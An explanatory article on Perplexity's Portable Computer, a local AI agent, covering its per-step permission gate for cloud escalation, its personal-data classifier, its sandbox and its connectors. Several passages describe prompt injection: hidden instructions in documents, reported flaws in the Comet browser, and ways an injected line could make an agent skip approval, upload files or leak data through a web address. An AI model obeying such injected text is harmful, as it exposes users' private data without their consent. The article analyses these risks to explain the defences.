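# How Perplexity's Portable Computer asks before using the cloud, and what security analysts objected to

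## Background: AI agents, local models and Perplexity's products before August 2026

Portable Computer is an AI agent from Perplexity, the company behind the AI search engine of the same name. It runs on the user's own machine and asks for approval before it sends any step of a task to a more powerful model over the internet. Perplexity launched it with the chipmaker Nvidia on 25 August 2026. The company's earlier agents did most of their reasoning on remote servers, whereas Portable Computer keeps private documents on the machine by default and asks before sending any of their contents to a cloud model. How much protection this gives depends on what leaves the machine and when.

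### How an agent handles a private file

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using files, programs and online services. A chatbot can explain investment fees, but an agent given a folder of brokerage statements can open each one, pick out the charges, add them up and write a report.

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026) describes the harness as "the scaffolding of prompts, tools, and orchestration logic around the model". The server, or inference engine, loads the model into memory and runs it. HotHardware's article on the launch of Portable Computer divides any local AI set-up into these three parts.

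The harness matters for privacy because a language model cannot open a file. At a press briefing the day before the launch, Perplexity showed its agent going through a retail investor's folder of 1099s, the American tax forms that report investment income, to look for unnecessary fees. A task like that runs roughly as follows. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model outputs an instruction to list the folder, and the harness returns the file names. The model then outputs an instruction to open the first form, and the harness reads the form from the disk and includes its text in the next message to the model. This process repeats for the other forms in the folder. The model therefore receives all or part of whatever the agent reads. Since a model keeps no memory between messages, the harness normally sends the accumulated text again at every step.

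Where all this text goes depends on where the model runs. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day, such as the largest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People normally use frontier models over the internet, because the developers keep them on their own servers and few private machines could hold them. A local model runs on the user's own hardware. It is usually much smaller and usually open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the numbers that make up the model (its parameters, or weights) so that anyone can download and run it.

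An agent that relies on a frontier model routinely sends the contents of private files to someone else's servers, even when nobody makes a mistake or breaks in. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC* treats this as normal for AI assistants. Local agents existed before August 2026, but users had to download a model, set up an inference server, connect the tools and tune the result until it ran at a tolerable speed.

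The forms in the demonstration also contain personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, such as the name, address and taxpayer number on a 1099. Plenty of confidential material is not PII. A company's unreleased sales figures, for example, identify nobody, but the company may guard them more closely than a postal address.

An agent can do harm by sending text to a server, but also by running programs on the machine. A sandbox, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, limits what the agent's tools can reach. If the agent writes a program to add up the fees, a sandbox can let that program open the tax folder but not the folder where the browser stores passwords. A connector extends the agent's reach by linking it to an outside service that it can read from or write to. For example, an agent with a Slack connector can post a finished analysis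 in a team's chat channel.

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in the material an agent reads. A model receives both the user's instructions and the text of a document as words in a message, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. If an attacker adds a line to a PDF, in white letters on a white page, telling the agent to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger, the model may obey it. In 2025, *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib) reported this kind of weakness in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib both worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but *Perplexity’s 31-year-old CEO horrified after seeing a student using his free AI* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that audits by both Brave and the security firm Guardio had flagged serious vulnerabilities, and that Comet could in some cases carry out instructions hidden in web pages.

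### From Computer to the hybrid orchestrator

Perplexity launched Computer, its agent for general office and research work, in late February 2026. Computer ran in the cloud. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reported that it divided each task among 19 models, using Claude Opus 4.6 for coordination and coding, Google's Gemini for deep research, and others for images, video and quick jobs. At first only subscribers to Max, Perplexity's most expensive tier for individuals, could use it.

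Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, presented the cloud as the safe place to run an agent. He was contrasting this with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people typically run on their own machines, with broad access to files, passwords and settings. Srinivas compared that approach to malware because such a program can easily damage data or expose sensitive information. Perplexity's Computer worked in a locked-down environment on remote servers and never had control of a user's laptop.

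The argument is sound but limited. An agent on a remote server cannot damage the user's disk or search folders unrelated to the task, but the user has to disclose every document the agent is to work on. Six months later Perplexity was offering a local agent as the private choice. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, since the first concerned damage to the machine and the second concerned who receives the data. Srinivas's original complaint still applies to a local agent, which is why Portable Computer comes with a sandbox.

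Personal Computer came between the two. Perplexity announced it on 11 March 2026 and launched it on the Mac in April. It removed part of the separation that Srinivas had praised. The user supplied a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, and left it running Perplexity's software. The agent could reach the files, applications and open sessions on that machine, while the orchestration and reasoning stayed in the cloud, according to Neowin's *Perplexity launches Personal Computer to turn your Mac mini into an AI* (2026). Users needed a place on a waiting list and a Max subscription, which cost $200 a month and included 10,000 computing credits.

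Perplexity argued that this was more secure than OpenClaw. Every sensitive action needed the user's explicit confirmation, the software kept a full audit log, and a remote kill switch could stop the agent. These are sensible controls on what an agent does, but they do much less to control where the text goes. Because the reasoning ran on Perplexity's servers, the agent could hardly work on a local file without sending its contents there, even if the user checked every sensitive action carefully. A log can show afterwards that a document left the machine, and a kill switch can prevent the next one from leaving, but neither can retrieve a document already sent.

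On 2 June 2026, at the Computex trade fair in Taipei, Srinivas appeared on stage with Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and announced software that would split a task between the user's machine and the cloud. Perplexity called it a hybrid local-server inference orchestrator. Inference means running a trained model, and an orchestrator assigns the parts of a task to different models. This one would also decide where each part ran. Perplexity planned to add it to Personal Computer in July.

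gmagazine (2026), in a repost of an article from the news site MarkTechPost, gives the fullest account of the mechanism. A compact model on the user's device was to look at each task or part of a task and judge whether it involved sensitive data, whether it needed heavy computation, and whether the device could handle it alone. The orchestrator would then keep the work local or pass it to a frontier model. Financial records, health information and personal files were the examples of data that should stay. Most real tasks mix easy and hard work, so the system would split them and coordinate the pieces.

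Cost was a motive as well as privacy. The Next Web's *Perplexity built an “air-traffic controller” that decides in real time* describes the orchestrator almost entirely in terms of cost. Summaries, formatting and simple classification would run on the PC's own processor, and multi-step reasoning would go to the data centre. Srinivas said at the time that customers were "freaking out" about their bills. Both motives favour keeping an easy step with private data on the PC, but they conflict when the step is hard. Analysing ten years of medical records, for example, is the kind of work that makes a frontier model worth paying for, but those records are also the kind of data a user would least like to send.

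What the user would have been asked is easy to misread in the coverage. The routing itself was to be automatic, and "invisible to the user" in The Next Web's phrase. Perplexity made a selling point of this: 林 (2026), in *Perplexity AI發表混合式本地伺服器推論技術*, reported for the Taiwanese site iThome that the company set its product apart from tools that leave the choice between cloud and local machine to the user. Yet gmagazine adds that the system would ask for permission before it sent *sensitive* tasks to the cloud. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally* has it simply that sensitive data would stay local. The accounts fit together if local processing was the rule for sensitive data and a permitted transfer the exception. On that reading, the plan came to this:

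| Local model's judgement of a step | Where the step would run | Question to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive, easy enough for the device | On the device | None |
| Not sensitive, too hard for the device | In the cloud | None |
| Sensitive, easy enough for the device | On the device | None |
| Sensitive, too hard for the device | On the device, or in the cloud with permission | Yes, before the step went to the cloud |

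The user is asked only in the last row, and only if the first column is right. If the local model mistook a sensitive document for a harmless one, the step would fall into the second row and the text would go to the cloud without the user being told. The promise therefore depended on a small model's judgement, and Perplexity had disclosed very little about how good that judgement was. Riethmüller, in *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud*, pointed out that the company had not explained how the local model would recognise sensitive data, or which metadata (information about a request, not its contents) might still reach Perplexity's servers.

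In June, Perplexity showed the orchestrator running in its Windows app on Intel's Core Ultra Series 3 processors and said the same software would run on other makers' chips, including Nvidia's. However, it debuted on Apple's Macs on 1 September under the name Hybrid Compute, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Perplexity introduces hybrid computing on the Mac*. Portable Computer had come out a week earlier.

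### Portable Computer at launch

Personal Computer and Portable Computer are separate products, though a couple of the launch reports write "Personal" where they mean "Portable". Voorhees (2026) explains in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* that Personal Computer could reach local files but did its AI processing mainly in the cloud, whereas Portable Computer works locally first and can pass work to the cloud with the user's permission. This permission differs from the one in the June plan because it covers any step that would go to a cloud model, whether or not the software has found something sensitive in it.

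Portable Computer combines a local agent's models, inference engine, harness, tools, connectors and sandbox in one package. At launch, it had connectors for Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Nate Kupp, the Perplexity vice president who presented the product, said it had "the exact same UI" as the cloud version of Computer.

Users could choose between two local models. Qwen 3.8 27B is an open-weight, 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. PPLX 27B is a version of that model that Perplexity trained further to adapt it to its own harness. Perplexity promised to add a third, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, later, and Tom's Guide reported that users would also be able to bring their own model and inference server. *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware*, analyst Quijano's account from the briefing,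 lists one more option at launch, the slightly larger Qwen 3.6 35B, which the other launch reports do not mention.

The hardware requirement follows from the size of these models, which must fit in the graphics processor's (GPU's) memory to run at a useful speed. Perplexity set the minimum at 24 gigabytes. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for open-weight models. Compressing it to four bits per parameter reduces that to about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves some room on a 24-gigabyte card for the text the model is working on. That text can take up a lot of space. In the demonstration Quijano watched, the machine was using 80% of its 128 gigabytes.

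Nvidia and Perplexity built the launch of Portable Computer around the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with a 20-core processor and a Blackwell-generation GPU that share memory. Gizmodo's *Perplexity Launches Local AI Model That Will Run on Your GPU* put the Spark's price at about five times that of a $900 Mac mini, or some $4,500. Portable Computer also ran on other manufacturers' versions of the same design, such as Dell's Pro Max with GB10.

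Reports disagree on whether Portable Computer ran on ordinary PCs with Nvidia RTX graphics cards on the first day. Nuñez, HotHardware, Tom's Guide, Gizmodo and TechSpot all say that it did, provided the PC used Linux, and TechSpot describes the RTX version as "available today". HotHardware lists the supported cards as the GeForce RTX 3090 and 4090, with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and the 5090, with 32. But Nvidia wrote in its 25 August announcement that support for GeForce RTX and RTX PRO cards was "coming soon". *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (Deutscher, 2026) likewise describes a product for the DGX Spark that a later update would bring to Windows machines with RTX cards.

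The first version is probably right. At the briefing, Kupp discussed the 24-gigabyte threshold for RTX cards as a fact about the release, and several reporters understood it that way. Nvidia's "coming soon" directly follows a sentence about optimising the software for the DGX Spark, so it may have meant optimised performance on RTX cards rather than the ability to run on them at all. Deutscher's account may reflect only the Windows schedule. The disagreement had ended by early September, when Nvidia published *Sparks Fly* (2026) for the IFA trade fair. *Sparks Fly* lists Portable Computer as available under Linux on RTX cards with at least 24 gigabytes.

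The software required Linux, either Ubuntu or DGX OS, the version Nvidia supplies with the DGX Spark. Perplexity scheduled Windows support for September and, at launch, had not announced Mac support. Tom's Guide and Quijano both conceded in otherwise friendly write-ups that few people owned suitable hardware. The early users were likely to be developers, enthusiasts and companies that had bought Nvidia workstations for other reasons.

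Portable Computer required a Perplexity subscription, even for someone who never meant to use the cloud. It was available on the Pro ($20 a month), Max ($200 a month), Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max plans, whereas Computer and Personal Computer had both launched on Max alone. Work on the user's own machine used no credits. A task used credits only when the user let a step go to one of the more than 15 frontier models that Perplexity offered in the cloud.

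## August 2026: how Portable Computer asks before using the cloud

When the local model cannot complete a step, Portable Computer can request a cloud escalation, which sends that one step to a cloud model or service. A permission gate blocks the escalation until the user approves it.

In the launch demonstration with the investor's folder of 1099s, the agent never asked to use the cloud. It found the unnecessary fees using only the local Qwen model, and Nuñez reports that the cloud credit counter stayed at zero.

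A harder question about the same folder would trigger the gate, though the escalation described from here on is hypothetical. Suppose the agent finds that the investor has $80,000 in a mutual fund that charges 0.95% a year, and that a similar fund charges 0.05%. Switching would save about $720 a year, but the investor would owe tax on any gain from selling. The investor bought the fund in dozens of small lots over ten years, most recently by automatically reinvesting dividends, so some lots show a gain and others a loss. American tax law disallows some or all of a loss if the investor buys the same fund within 30 days before or after the sale, and a reinvested dividend counts as a purchase. A small model could easily get the order and timing of the sales wrong.

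The escalation would then go through these stages:

| Stage | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| The user switches cloud escalation on | The user |
| The agent reaches a step that needs current information or stronger reasoning | The local model |
| The harness assembles the outbound context, the text that would leave the machine | The harness, perhaps with the local model's help |
| A classifier checks that text for personal information | The classifier |
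| The user sees the text and approves or refuses | The user |
| The harness sends the approved text | Fixed code |
| The cloud model returns written advice | The cloud model |
| The agent carries on with the task | The local model |

Parts of the right-hand column are inferred, because the launch reports use component names loosely. In gmagazine's repost of MarkTechPost's launch article, the "orchestrator" stops and asks, and the "harness" selects the text, checks it and displays it. The orchestrator seems to be the local model when it runs the job, since the same article gives the download size of a "Qwen 3.8 27B orchestrator".

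### Two levels of consent

The user must switch escalation on and then approve each transfer. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Perplexity Computer Breakdown (2026)*, calls escalation "opt-in and gated per step". Most of the other launch reports mention only the approval of each step, so little is known about the switch. If escalation is opt-in, it is off by default, and the agent can reason only with the local model until the user turns it on.

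The switch controls whether the agent may ask to use the cloud, but not which files it may ask about. Tom's Guide considers it convenient that users don't have to choose a privacy mode or write routing rules, because the system decides during the task when to ask. None of the launch reports describes a way to permanently exclude a folder of tax documents from escalation. An investor who wants the cloud's help with a holiday itinerary, but never with tax forms, would have to switch escalation off before opening the tax folder or refuse each request.

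Most of the protection therefore comes from the second level. An approval covers one transfer and does not carry over to the next step of the task or to a later session. If the investor approves a question about one fund, the agent has to ask again before sending a question about another fund, a follow-up about the first, or a similar question the next morning. This is stricter than the permissions on a phone, where one approval can give an app lasting access to the camera.

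How strict the approval gate is in practice depends on what counts as a step, which the reports don't define. tbreak, a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, lists Perplexity's search and its "wide and deep research" among the services the agent can escalate to. Deep research runs many searches to answer one question, so one approval might start dozens of searches in the cloud. This doesn't necessarily weaken the gate, because the service can only work from the text the user approved, but the user would not see each search.

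### When the local model asks for help

There are two main reasons to escalate. One is that the task needs current information. A local model's training data stops at a certain date, so the model lacks this year's tax thresholds unless somebody supplies them. The other is that the step needs better reasoning than a 27-billion-parameter model can offer, as with the order of sales in the example.

The two reasons lead to different disclosures. To find the tax thresholds, the agent only needs to send a search query such as "2026 long-term capital gains tax rates", which reveals almost nothing about the investor. Pan's *What Is Perplexity Portable Computer?* gives a similar example, in which an agent analyses confidential documents on the device and requests only market data from a cloud service. But a query can also reveal private facts. If the agent searched for complaints about the investor's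 financial adviser by name and town, the query alone would reveal who advises the investor.

It is slightly unclear whether a query that contains nothing from the user's files needs approval. According to Android Authority, Perplexity says the agent will always ask before it uses web search or a frontier model. Pan, whose company makes home servers, describes a narrower promise, that the system asks when content from the device has to go to a cloud service. Read literally, this means a query without such content could go out without approval. The broader promise is probably the right one, because Pan's own diagram also puts the permission request before web searches, and gmagazine and tbreak both describe the system asking before a search.

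Nobody outside Perplexity knows how well the local model detects tasks it can't handle. According to Pan, Perplexity says it trained the model to finish as much as possible locally. This should reduce the number of requests to use the cloud and the amount of text that leaves the machine. It also makes the model more likely to give a confident wrong answer about the tax lots without requesting cloud help. The user would then see no prompt and might conclude that the question was easy.

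The harness may catch some of these cases. Nuñez mentions "self-verification hooks", small checks that monitor the health of a task, and Deutscher mentions a mechanism that checks responses for accuracy. Neither says that a failed check leads to an escalation, though that would be an obvious use.

Long documents are another likely source of trouble. Qwen 3.8 27B accepts roughly 260,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but Perplexity found that it starts to perform worse at about 100,000. Ten years of brokerage statements could exceed that. The harness therefore summarises older text as the task goes on, to keep the total below the limit. By the time the agent reaches the hard question, it may be working partly from summaries that leave out a date or purchase price the answer depends on.

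### What goes into the outbound context

Once the local model judges that it needs help, the harness assembles the context to send to the cloud. gmagazine says only that the harness "selects the relevant context". This selection largely determines how much the investor would disclose, and it can vary widely for the same question. The table compares a narrow and a broad selection for the hypothetical escalation.

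| | Narrow outbound context | Broad outbound context |
|---|---|---|
| Text included | The question, both funds' fees, and a list of lots with dates, costs and current values | The same question, with the full text of the latest brokerage statement and the year's 1099s |
| Identity | Not stated | Name, home address, account number, and all or part of the taxpayer number |
| Finances | One holding of $80,000 | Every holding and balance, with the year's dividends, interest and sales |
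| Other people | None | Any joint owner of the account, and the financial adviser |
| Length | About a page | Perhaps 30 pages |
| Likely gap in the advice | A recent purchase of the same fund in another account could go unmentioned | Fewer gaps, because more of the record is there |

The narrow version would normally be enough, because the order in which to sell the lots depends on dates, costs and values, not on where the investor lives. The agent could disclose even less by asking only for the general method, with no figures, and applying it on the machine to the real lots. That would reveal little more than that a subscriber is thinking about selling a fund.

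The broad version still has some merit, though, because an agent that cannot reliably identify what matters may include too much. The rule about purchases within 30 days applies across all of an investor's accounts, so a list of lots from one account may omit the purchase that makes the plan fail. A small model that cannot apply the tax rule well enough to answer the question may also be unable to choose the right extract.

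Whether Portable Computer tends to send narrow or broad extracts is not public, and it is unclear what selects them. The local model may write a question and pick the passages itself, or the harness may apply a fixed rule, such as including whatever the agent read most recently. Under that rule, the size of the disclosure would depend on what the agent happened to read last, which might be a full statement.

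Although the narrow version names nobody, Perplexity could still connect the $80,000 holding with a paying customer, because it has to charge the credits for an escalation to a subscriber's account. The reports do not say whether a cloud model's developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would receive anything that identifies the subscriber.

### The check for personal information

Before the user sees the request, a classifier, which is a program that sorts its input into categories, checks the outbound context for personal information. A simple pattern can find information with a recognisable format, such as an American social security number, which has nine digits, usually in groups of three, two and four. Names and addresses have no fixed format, so finding them takes a program that has learned from examples how they appear in text.

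The reports disagree about what happens when the classifier flags something. According to gmagazine, the harness runs the check and then shows the user exactly what would leave the machine. The user can still approve the transfer, so a flag is at most a warning. Zeeb says the check "blocks flagged content from upload", which could mean that the harness removes the flagged passages and sends the rest, or that a single flag stops the whole transfer.

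The difference matters for the tax folder. If flags only inform, the investor can send the broad version, taxpayer number included, with one careless approval. If flags block, the most obvious identifiers stay on the machine whatever the user does, but false alarms would also remove text the cloud model needs. For example, brokerage statements identify each fund by a nine-character code called a CUSIP. Many of these codes are all digits, so a crude pattern could flag one as a social security number.

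gmagazine's version is more likely to be right. Zeeb writes for Vellum, a company that sells a competing assistant, and names the MarkTechPost article among the sources for the piece. That article, in gmagazine's repost, has the harness showing the text to the user and has nothing about blocking. Zeeb also seems to have misread the neighbouring sentence. In the MarkTechPost article the cloud model *returns* text guidance, whereas Zeeb has Portable Computer *sending* text guidance in place of documents. The blocking claim may come from the same hurried reading, although Zeeb also drew on Perplexity's launch post and could have found it there. Without confirmation from Perplexity, a user would do well to assume that flagged text can leave the machine.

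Under either version, any personal information the classifier misses is still unflagged when the user makes a decision. Perplexity has published no error rate for this check. Suppose, hypothetically, that the classifier misses 5% of personal details and that misses are independent. The chance of at least one miss is then 5% in an outbound context with one personal detail, but 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in one with 20. A classifier that performs well on short extracts could therefore still miss something in most long ones.

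Even a perfect classifier would miss some of what the investor might want to keep private. The $80,000 holding and the plan to sell it don't identify anyone, so the narrow version could contain both and still pass the check without a flag.

### Approval and refusal

The user now sees the request, including the actual text to be sent, according to gmagazine, the only launch report to give this detail. The others say only that the agent asks permission, which could mean a box with the words "Use a cloud model for this step?" and two buttons. A user could approve a box like that without learning whether the narrow or the broad version was about to be sent. If gmagazine is right, the investor can read the list of lots and see that it contains no name or account number before approving it.

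The wording and layout of the prompt are not public, and several things about it would affect the decision:

- whether it highlights the passages that the classifier flagged
- whether it names the cloud model that would receive the text, out of the more than 15 on offer
- whether it gives the cost in credits, since an approval is also a purchase
- whether the user can edit the text before sending it

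Editing would matter most for the tax folder. An investor shown the broad version could delete the 1099s and send the rest. An investor who can only approve or refuse must either disclose all 30 pages or give up the cloud model's help with that step.

The gate's reliability depends on what holds the text back while the user decides. The local model may have an instruction to ask before it contacts the cloud. Models follow such instructions most of the time, but they can make mistakes, and a prompt injection hidden in one of the investment documents might cause the model to skip the question. Alternatively, the harness may contain the only route to the cloud models, with code that keeps the route closed until the user approves. The local model could then request an escalation but could not carry one out.

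gmagazine's account favours the second possibility, because there the harness runs the check and displays the text before any call to the cloud. Deutscher's article adds that Portable Computer blocks unauthorised network connections, which would stop the local model from going around the harness. Still, as Zeeb points out, the software is closed source. Outsiders cannot read the code to see how the gate works, and the same goes for the classifier and the sandbox that confines the agent's tools.

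A gate in the code also has to handle cases where the user is away. Pan lists a scheduler and a durable task queue among the parts of Portable Computer that run on the device, so a user can start a long job and leave it. If the agent reached the question about the tax lots at two in the morning, nobody would be there to approve the transfer. Under a strict reading of Perplexity's promise, the job could only wait until morning or go on without the cloud, and the company has not said which it chose.

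It is similarly unclear what the agent does if the investor refuses. It could attempt the step with the local model, skip the step and finish the rest of the report, or stop altogether. It could also request permission again a minute later with a slightly different extract. Attempting the step locally seems the most natural design, since Portable Computer can work without the cloud. But by then the local model has already classified the step as too hard for it. Unless the agent notes this in the finished report, the investor might rely on a selling plan without knowing that the agent had requested help with it.

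### Advice from the cloud model

If the investor approves, the harness sends the outbound context to one of the cloud models, which acts only as an adviser. It returns written guidance and, according to gmagazine, never gets direct access to the local files, the tools or the conversation. Deutscher similarly reports that Portable Computer does not give external tools access to files on the device.

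This is a large change from Perplexity's earlier agents. In Personal Computer, a cloud model could request one file after another, whereas the adviser in Portable Computer receives one extract. If it needs to know whether the investor holds the same fund in a retirement account, it cannot open the retirement statement and can only mention the gap in its answer. It also cannot delete a file, run a program or send an email.

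A single escalation can disclose at most the text that the user approved. This limit holds even if the cloud model behaves badly or an attacker has tampered with it, because the model has no way to fetch more. However, the advice can be no better than the extract. An adviser who saw only the narrow version might recommend a sale that a purchase in the other account would make pointless.

In the example, the cloud model might advise the investor to turn off automatic dividend reinvestment, wait until more than 30 days after the last reinvestment, and then sell the lots that show a loss. It might suggest selling the lots with gains afterwards, but keeping any owned for less than a year, because a lower tax rate usually applies after that. The local model receives this advice and has the real statements, so it can match the advice to particular lots, work out the earliest sale date and add the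 plan to the report on fees. It could also misapply the advice, and the cloud model couldn't correct the mistake because it never receives the result.

The approved text has reached Perplexity's servers. At launch, it was unclear how long the company keeps such text or what else it may do with it. Autobound (2026), a service that compiles company news for sales teams, reproduces part of The Register's launch report. According to that report, Perplexity's privacy policy did not specifically mention Portable Computer, though it did show that the company collected a good deal of data through its other services. In the same report, Perplexity says that with local inference "private tokens never need to be transmitted to remote clusters". That is true of the demonstration as Kupp ran it. In the hypothetical version, the investor's list of lots has left the machine. If the local model then finds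 the purchase in the retirement account and needs to send a query about it, the harness has to assemble a new outbound context and the investor has to decide again whether to approve it.

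## What the permission gate protects, and other ways data can leave the machine

The permission gate is for people with files they would not upload to an AI service. gmagazine expects the buyers to come from finance, law, healthcare, government, defence and engineering, where contracts or rules about data location can prevent the use of a cloud model. A company's private source code is similarly sensitive because it can reveal an unreleased product, and programmers sometimes leave passwords in it.

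The gate most directly addresses silent fallback, in which a supposedly local agent switches to a cloud model when it gets stuck. Tom's Guide points out that such an agent loses much of its privacy if it "quietly falls back to the cloud" on hard tasks. The user would probably never notice, because the answer would be better.

Silent fallback would also cost money, since cloud steps use credits. An agent working overnight through several hundred contracts could fall back to the cloud on each one and leave the user with a large bill. With the gate, the user has to approve each of those steps first. Approving each step doesn't necessarily limit its cost, though, and a deep research run may cost far more than a short question to a cloud model.

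The permission gate does not prevent harm that involves no cloud service, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. Data can also leave the machine without going through a cloud model.

### Routes out of the machine

Some of the routes below appear in the launch coverage, and others follow from how the product works. "Not documented" means neither the press reports nor Nvidia's posts settle the matter.

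| Route | What could leave | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, for one step | The outbound context | The permission gate |
| Cloud model, chosen for a whole task | Potentially everything the agent reads | Not documented |
| Perplexity's web search and deep research | The query, with any private facts in it | The permission gate, by most accounts |
| Web pages the agent opens itself | The page's address, which can contain data | Not documented, though the sandbox may limit it |
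| Connectors (Slack, Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub) | Messages, emails, documents and code | Possibly a separate approval; the reports are unclear |
| Commands and programs the agent runs | Any file they can open | The sandbox, and some human supervision |
| The user's own inference server | All the text the model works on, if the server is on another machine | The user's choice of server; any further check is not documented |
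| Account and usage data | Sign-in details, credit use, perhaps error reports | Not documented |

As with the cloud models, the agent asks before it uses Perplexity's search, tbreak reports. But if the agent already has a web address, it can request the page directly from the site, without Perplexity's search service. An attacker can get the agent to open an address that ends in, say, the investor's account balance. Whoever runs the site then receives the balance, even if the page is blank.

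A user might also hand a whole task to the cloud. In its launch-day post, Nvidia mentions an "option to switch between local and cloud models" and recommends cloud models for complex work. This may be a loose description of escalation. But if it means users can pick a cloud model from a menu, that choice might count as consent for the whole task. The cloud model would then receive whatever the agent read, as with Perplexity's earlier agents.

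Users who distrust Perplexity's choice of models can open another route for data to leave the machine by supplying their own model and inference server, which Portable Computer supports, according to gmagazine. If that server is a rented machine in a data centre, private text goes there at every step, though the user may still think of the set-up as local. The server might also be another PC in the same house. In September Nvidia announced PAIR, a free tool that passes inference requests to idle computers on a home network. It works with two popular programs for running local models, but Nvidia doesn't list Portable Computer as compatible.

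The least visible way for data to leave the machine is through account and usage reporting. Portable Computer needs a paid subscription, so it presumably contacts Perplexity's servers to verify the subscription, and it must report credit use after an escalation. Many applications also send usage statistics and crash reports. A crash report can include the name of the open file, which may itself be private, such as "divorce settlement draft 3". None of the launch reports lists the account and usage data that Portable Computer collects.

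Dictation and the search index of the user's files often depend on a server, but tbreak reports that both run on the device, so the table does not include them.

### The sandbox around the agent's tools

The agent can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A command can count the rows in a spreadsheet or copy the spreadsheet to a stranger's server. Neither involves a cloud model, so the permission gate doesn't apply. HotHardware says that the agent runs commands "with human supervision", which might mean that the user approves each command or only that the user can watch.

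The sandbox is the better-documented control. According to gmagazine, the operating system enforces limits on processes, file paths and network access. Suppose the agent writes a short program to add up the fees in the investor's 1099s, and a prompt injection in one of the forms leads it to add a line that uploads the whole folder. The program can open the forms, but when it tries to connect to the attacker's server, the operating system blocks the connection. The protection works even though the injection has manipulated the model, because the operating system applies its rules regardless of the model's output.

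The limits on files matter even when the network is closed, because whatever a command reads can end up in the text the local model works on, and then in a later escalation or Slack message. The limits on processes stop a command from interfering with other programs, such as a browser that has its own internet connection.

It is unclear how tight these limits are. Deutscher reports that the sandbox keeps models out of parts of the operating system that aren't relevant to their work, but does not explain who or what decides which parts are relevant. It also matters whether the limits cover reading or only writing. Zed, a code editor with its own AI agent, publishes this sort of detail. Its sandbox restricts where the agent's terminal commands can write, which outside hosts they can contact, and which hosts the agent can load web pages from. Zed's documentation says the agent's other tools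 run outside the sandbox, though permission settings still apply to them. The Tom's Guide reviewer wanted similar information from Perplexity about what its agent can access and who controls the agent's permissions.

A sandbox may also fail to start. On Linux, for example, Zed's sandbox needs a program called Bubblewrap, which might not be installed. If Portable Computer's sandbox fails to start, it refuses to run the agent's commands rather than running them without protection. Nuñez writes that the harness disables itself, while gmagazine says only that tool execution stops, which might still let the user chat with the model. Like the permission gate, this design prevents a silent switch to a less private way of working.

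Nuñez contrasts this with open-source harnesses that by default run commands with the user's full permissions. With such a harness, the fee program could open any file the investor can, including saved passwords and the keys for logging in to other computers. It could also send those files anywhere, so the injected upload would succeed.

This is a difference in defaults, since open-source agents can also run in sandboxes. Users can install OpenClaw in a sandbox on the same DGX Spark by running one command and following a wizard, according to Nvidia's guide to its NemoClaw package. In June, Nvidia also said that OpenClaw and another open-source agent, Hermes, would build its OpenShell security software into their new Windows apps. Still, many people never change a default. Srinivas told Goldman that Perplexity's own engineers took a long time to set up OpenClaw, and he listed permissions among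 the difficulties. A user who has struggled with the setup may not go on to add a sandbox.

### Connectors and the Slack demonstration

A sandbox that blocked every connection would also block services such as Slack, so a connector has to reach its service either through an opening in the sandbox or through the harness outside it. gmagazine reports that the connectors route through the local orchestrator, which suggests that they use the harness. This would be safer if the orchestrator checked each request, because a simple opening for GitHub's servers would let a program upload files to an attacker's account as easily as to the user's own.

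Nuñez reports that Perplexity rebuilt its Gmail and GitHub connectors as compact command-line tools. The usual format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), fills much of a small model's limited context with tool descriptions. The change makes the agent more efficient, but it may also let the agent use a connector much like any other command. If so, a one-line command could read a local file and pass its contents to Gmail.

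Consent also works differently for connectors. The gate asks the user to approve each transfer, whereas a user normally signs in to a service like Gmail once, and the software keeps its access until the user withdraws it. Reading email through a connector discloses little, because Google already holds the emails, but writing through one can send Google, or anyone else, something that was previously only on the user's machine.

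The second launch demonstration showed the agent using a connector to post to Slack. Kupp played a startup founder and asked the agent to analyse a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) locally and then post its findings to a Slack channel. The file recorded how far new users got after installing the startup's product.

In an example with invented numbers, the file shows that 10,000 people installed the product, 6,000 created an account and 1,500 completed a first task. The local model writes a program to count the users at each stage, and the program runs in the sandbox. The model receives the three totals, calculates that 75% of account holders never completed a task, and drafts a message saying so. The connector posts the message to Slack.

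The task used no cloud model, so the permission gate had nothing to block and no credits were spent. The file stayed on the machine, but its most sensitive finding is now on Slack's servers, where everyone in the channel can read it, possibly including contractors or a partner company's staff. A competitor or a nervous investor would care more about the 75% figure than about the thousands of rows behind it.

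The founder asked for this Slack message, so it isn't a leak in the ordinary sense. But the founder made the request before the findings existed and could not have known what the message would contain. The agent might have quoted users' complaints along with their email addresses. In a cloud escalation, the classifier would check the text for personal information and the founder would see it before it left the machine. No launch report describes either safeguard for a Slack message.

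It is hard to tell from the reports whether the agent asks permission before it posts. The best evidence that it does is Deutscher's article, which says that Portable Computer requests permission before sending data to "external tools", just after mentioning GitHub and similar services. tbreak says the agent asks before "anything leaves the machine", which would include Slack if taken literally, but the sentence is about escalating to Perplexity's own cloud services. But Nuñez mentions no approval in the demonstration, and Nvidia's September post describes an almost identical task in which the agent posts its insights "straight to the team's Slack channel". Perplexity may well count the user's original request as permission. Until the company says otherwise, it is safer to assume that the agent can post a message the user hasn't read.

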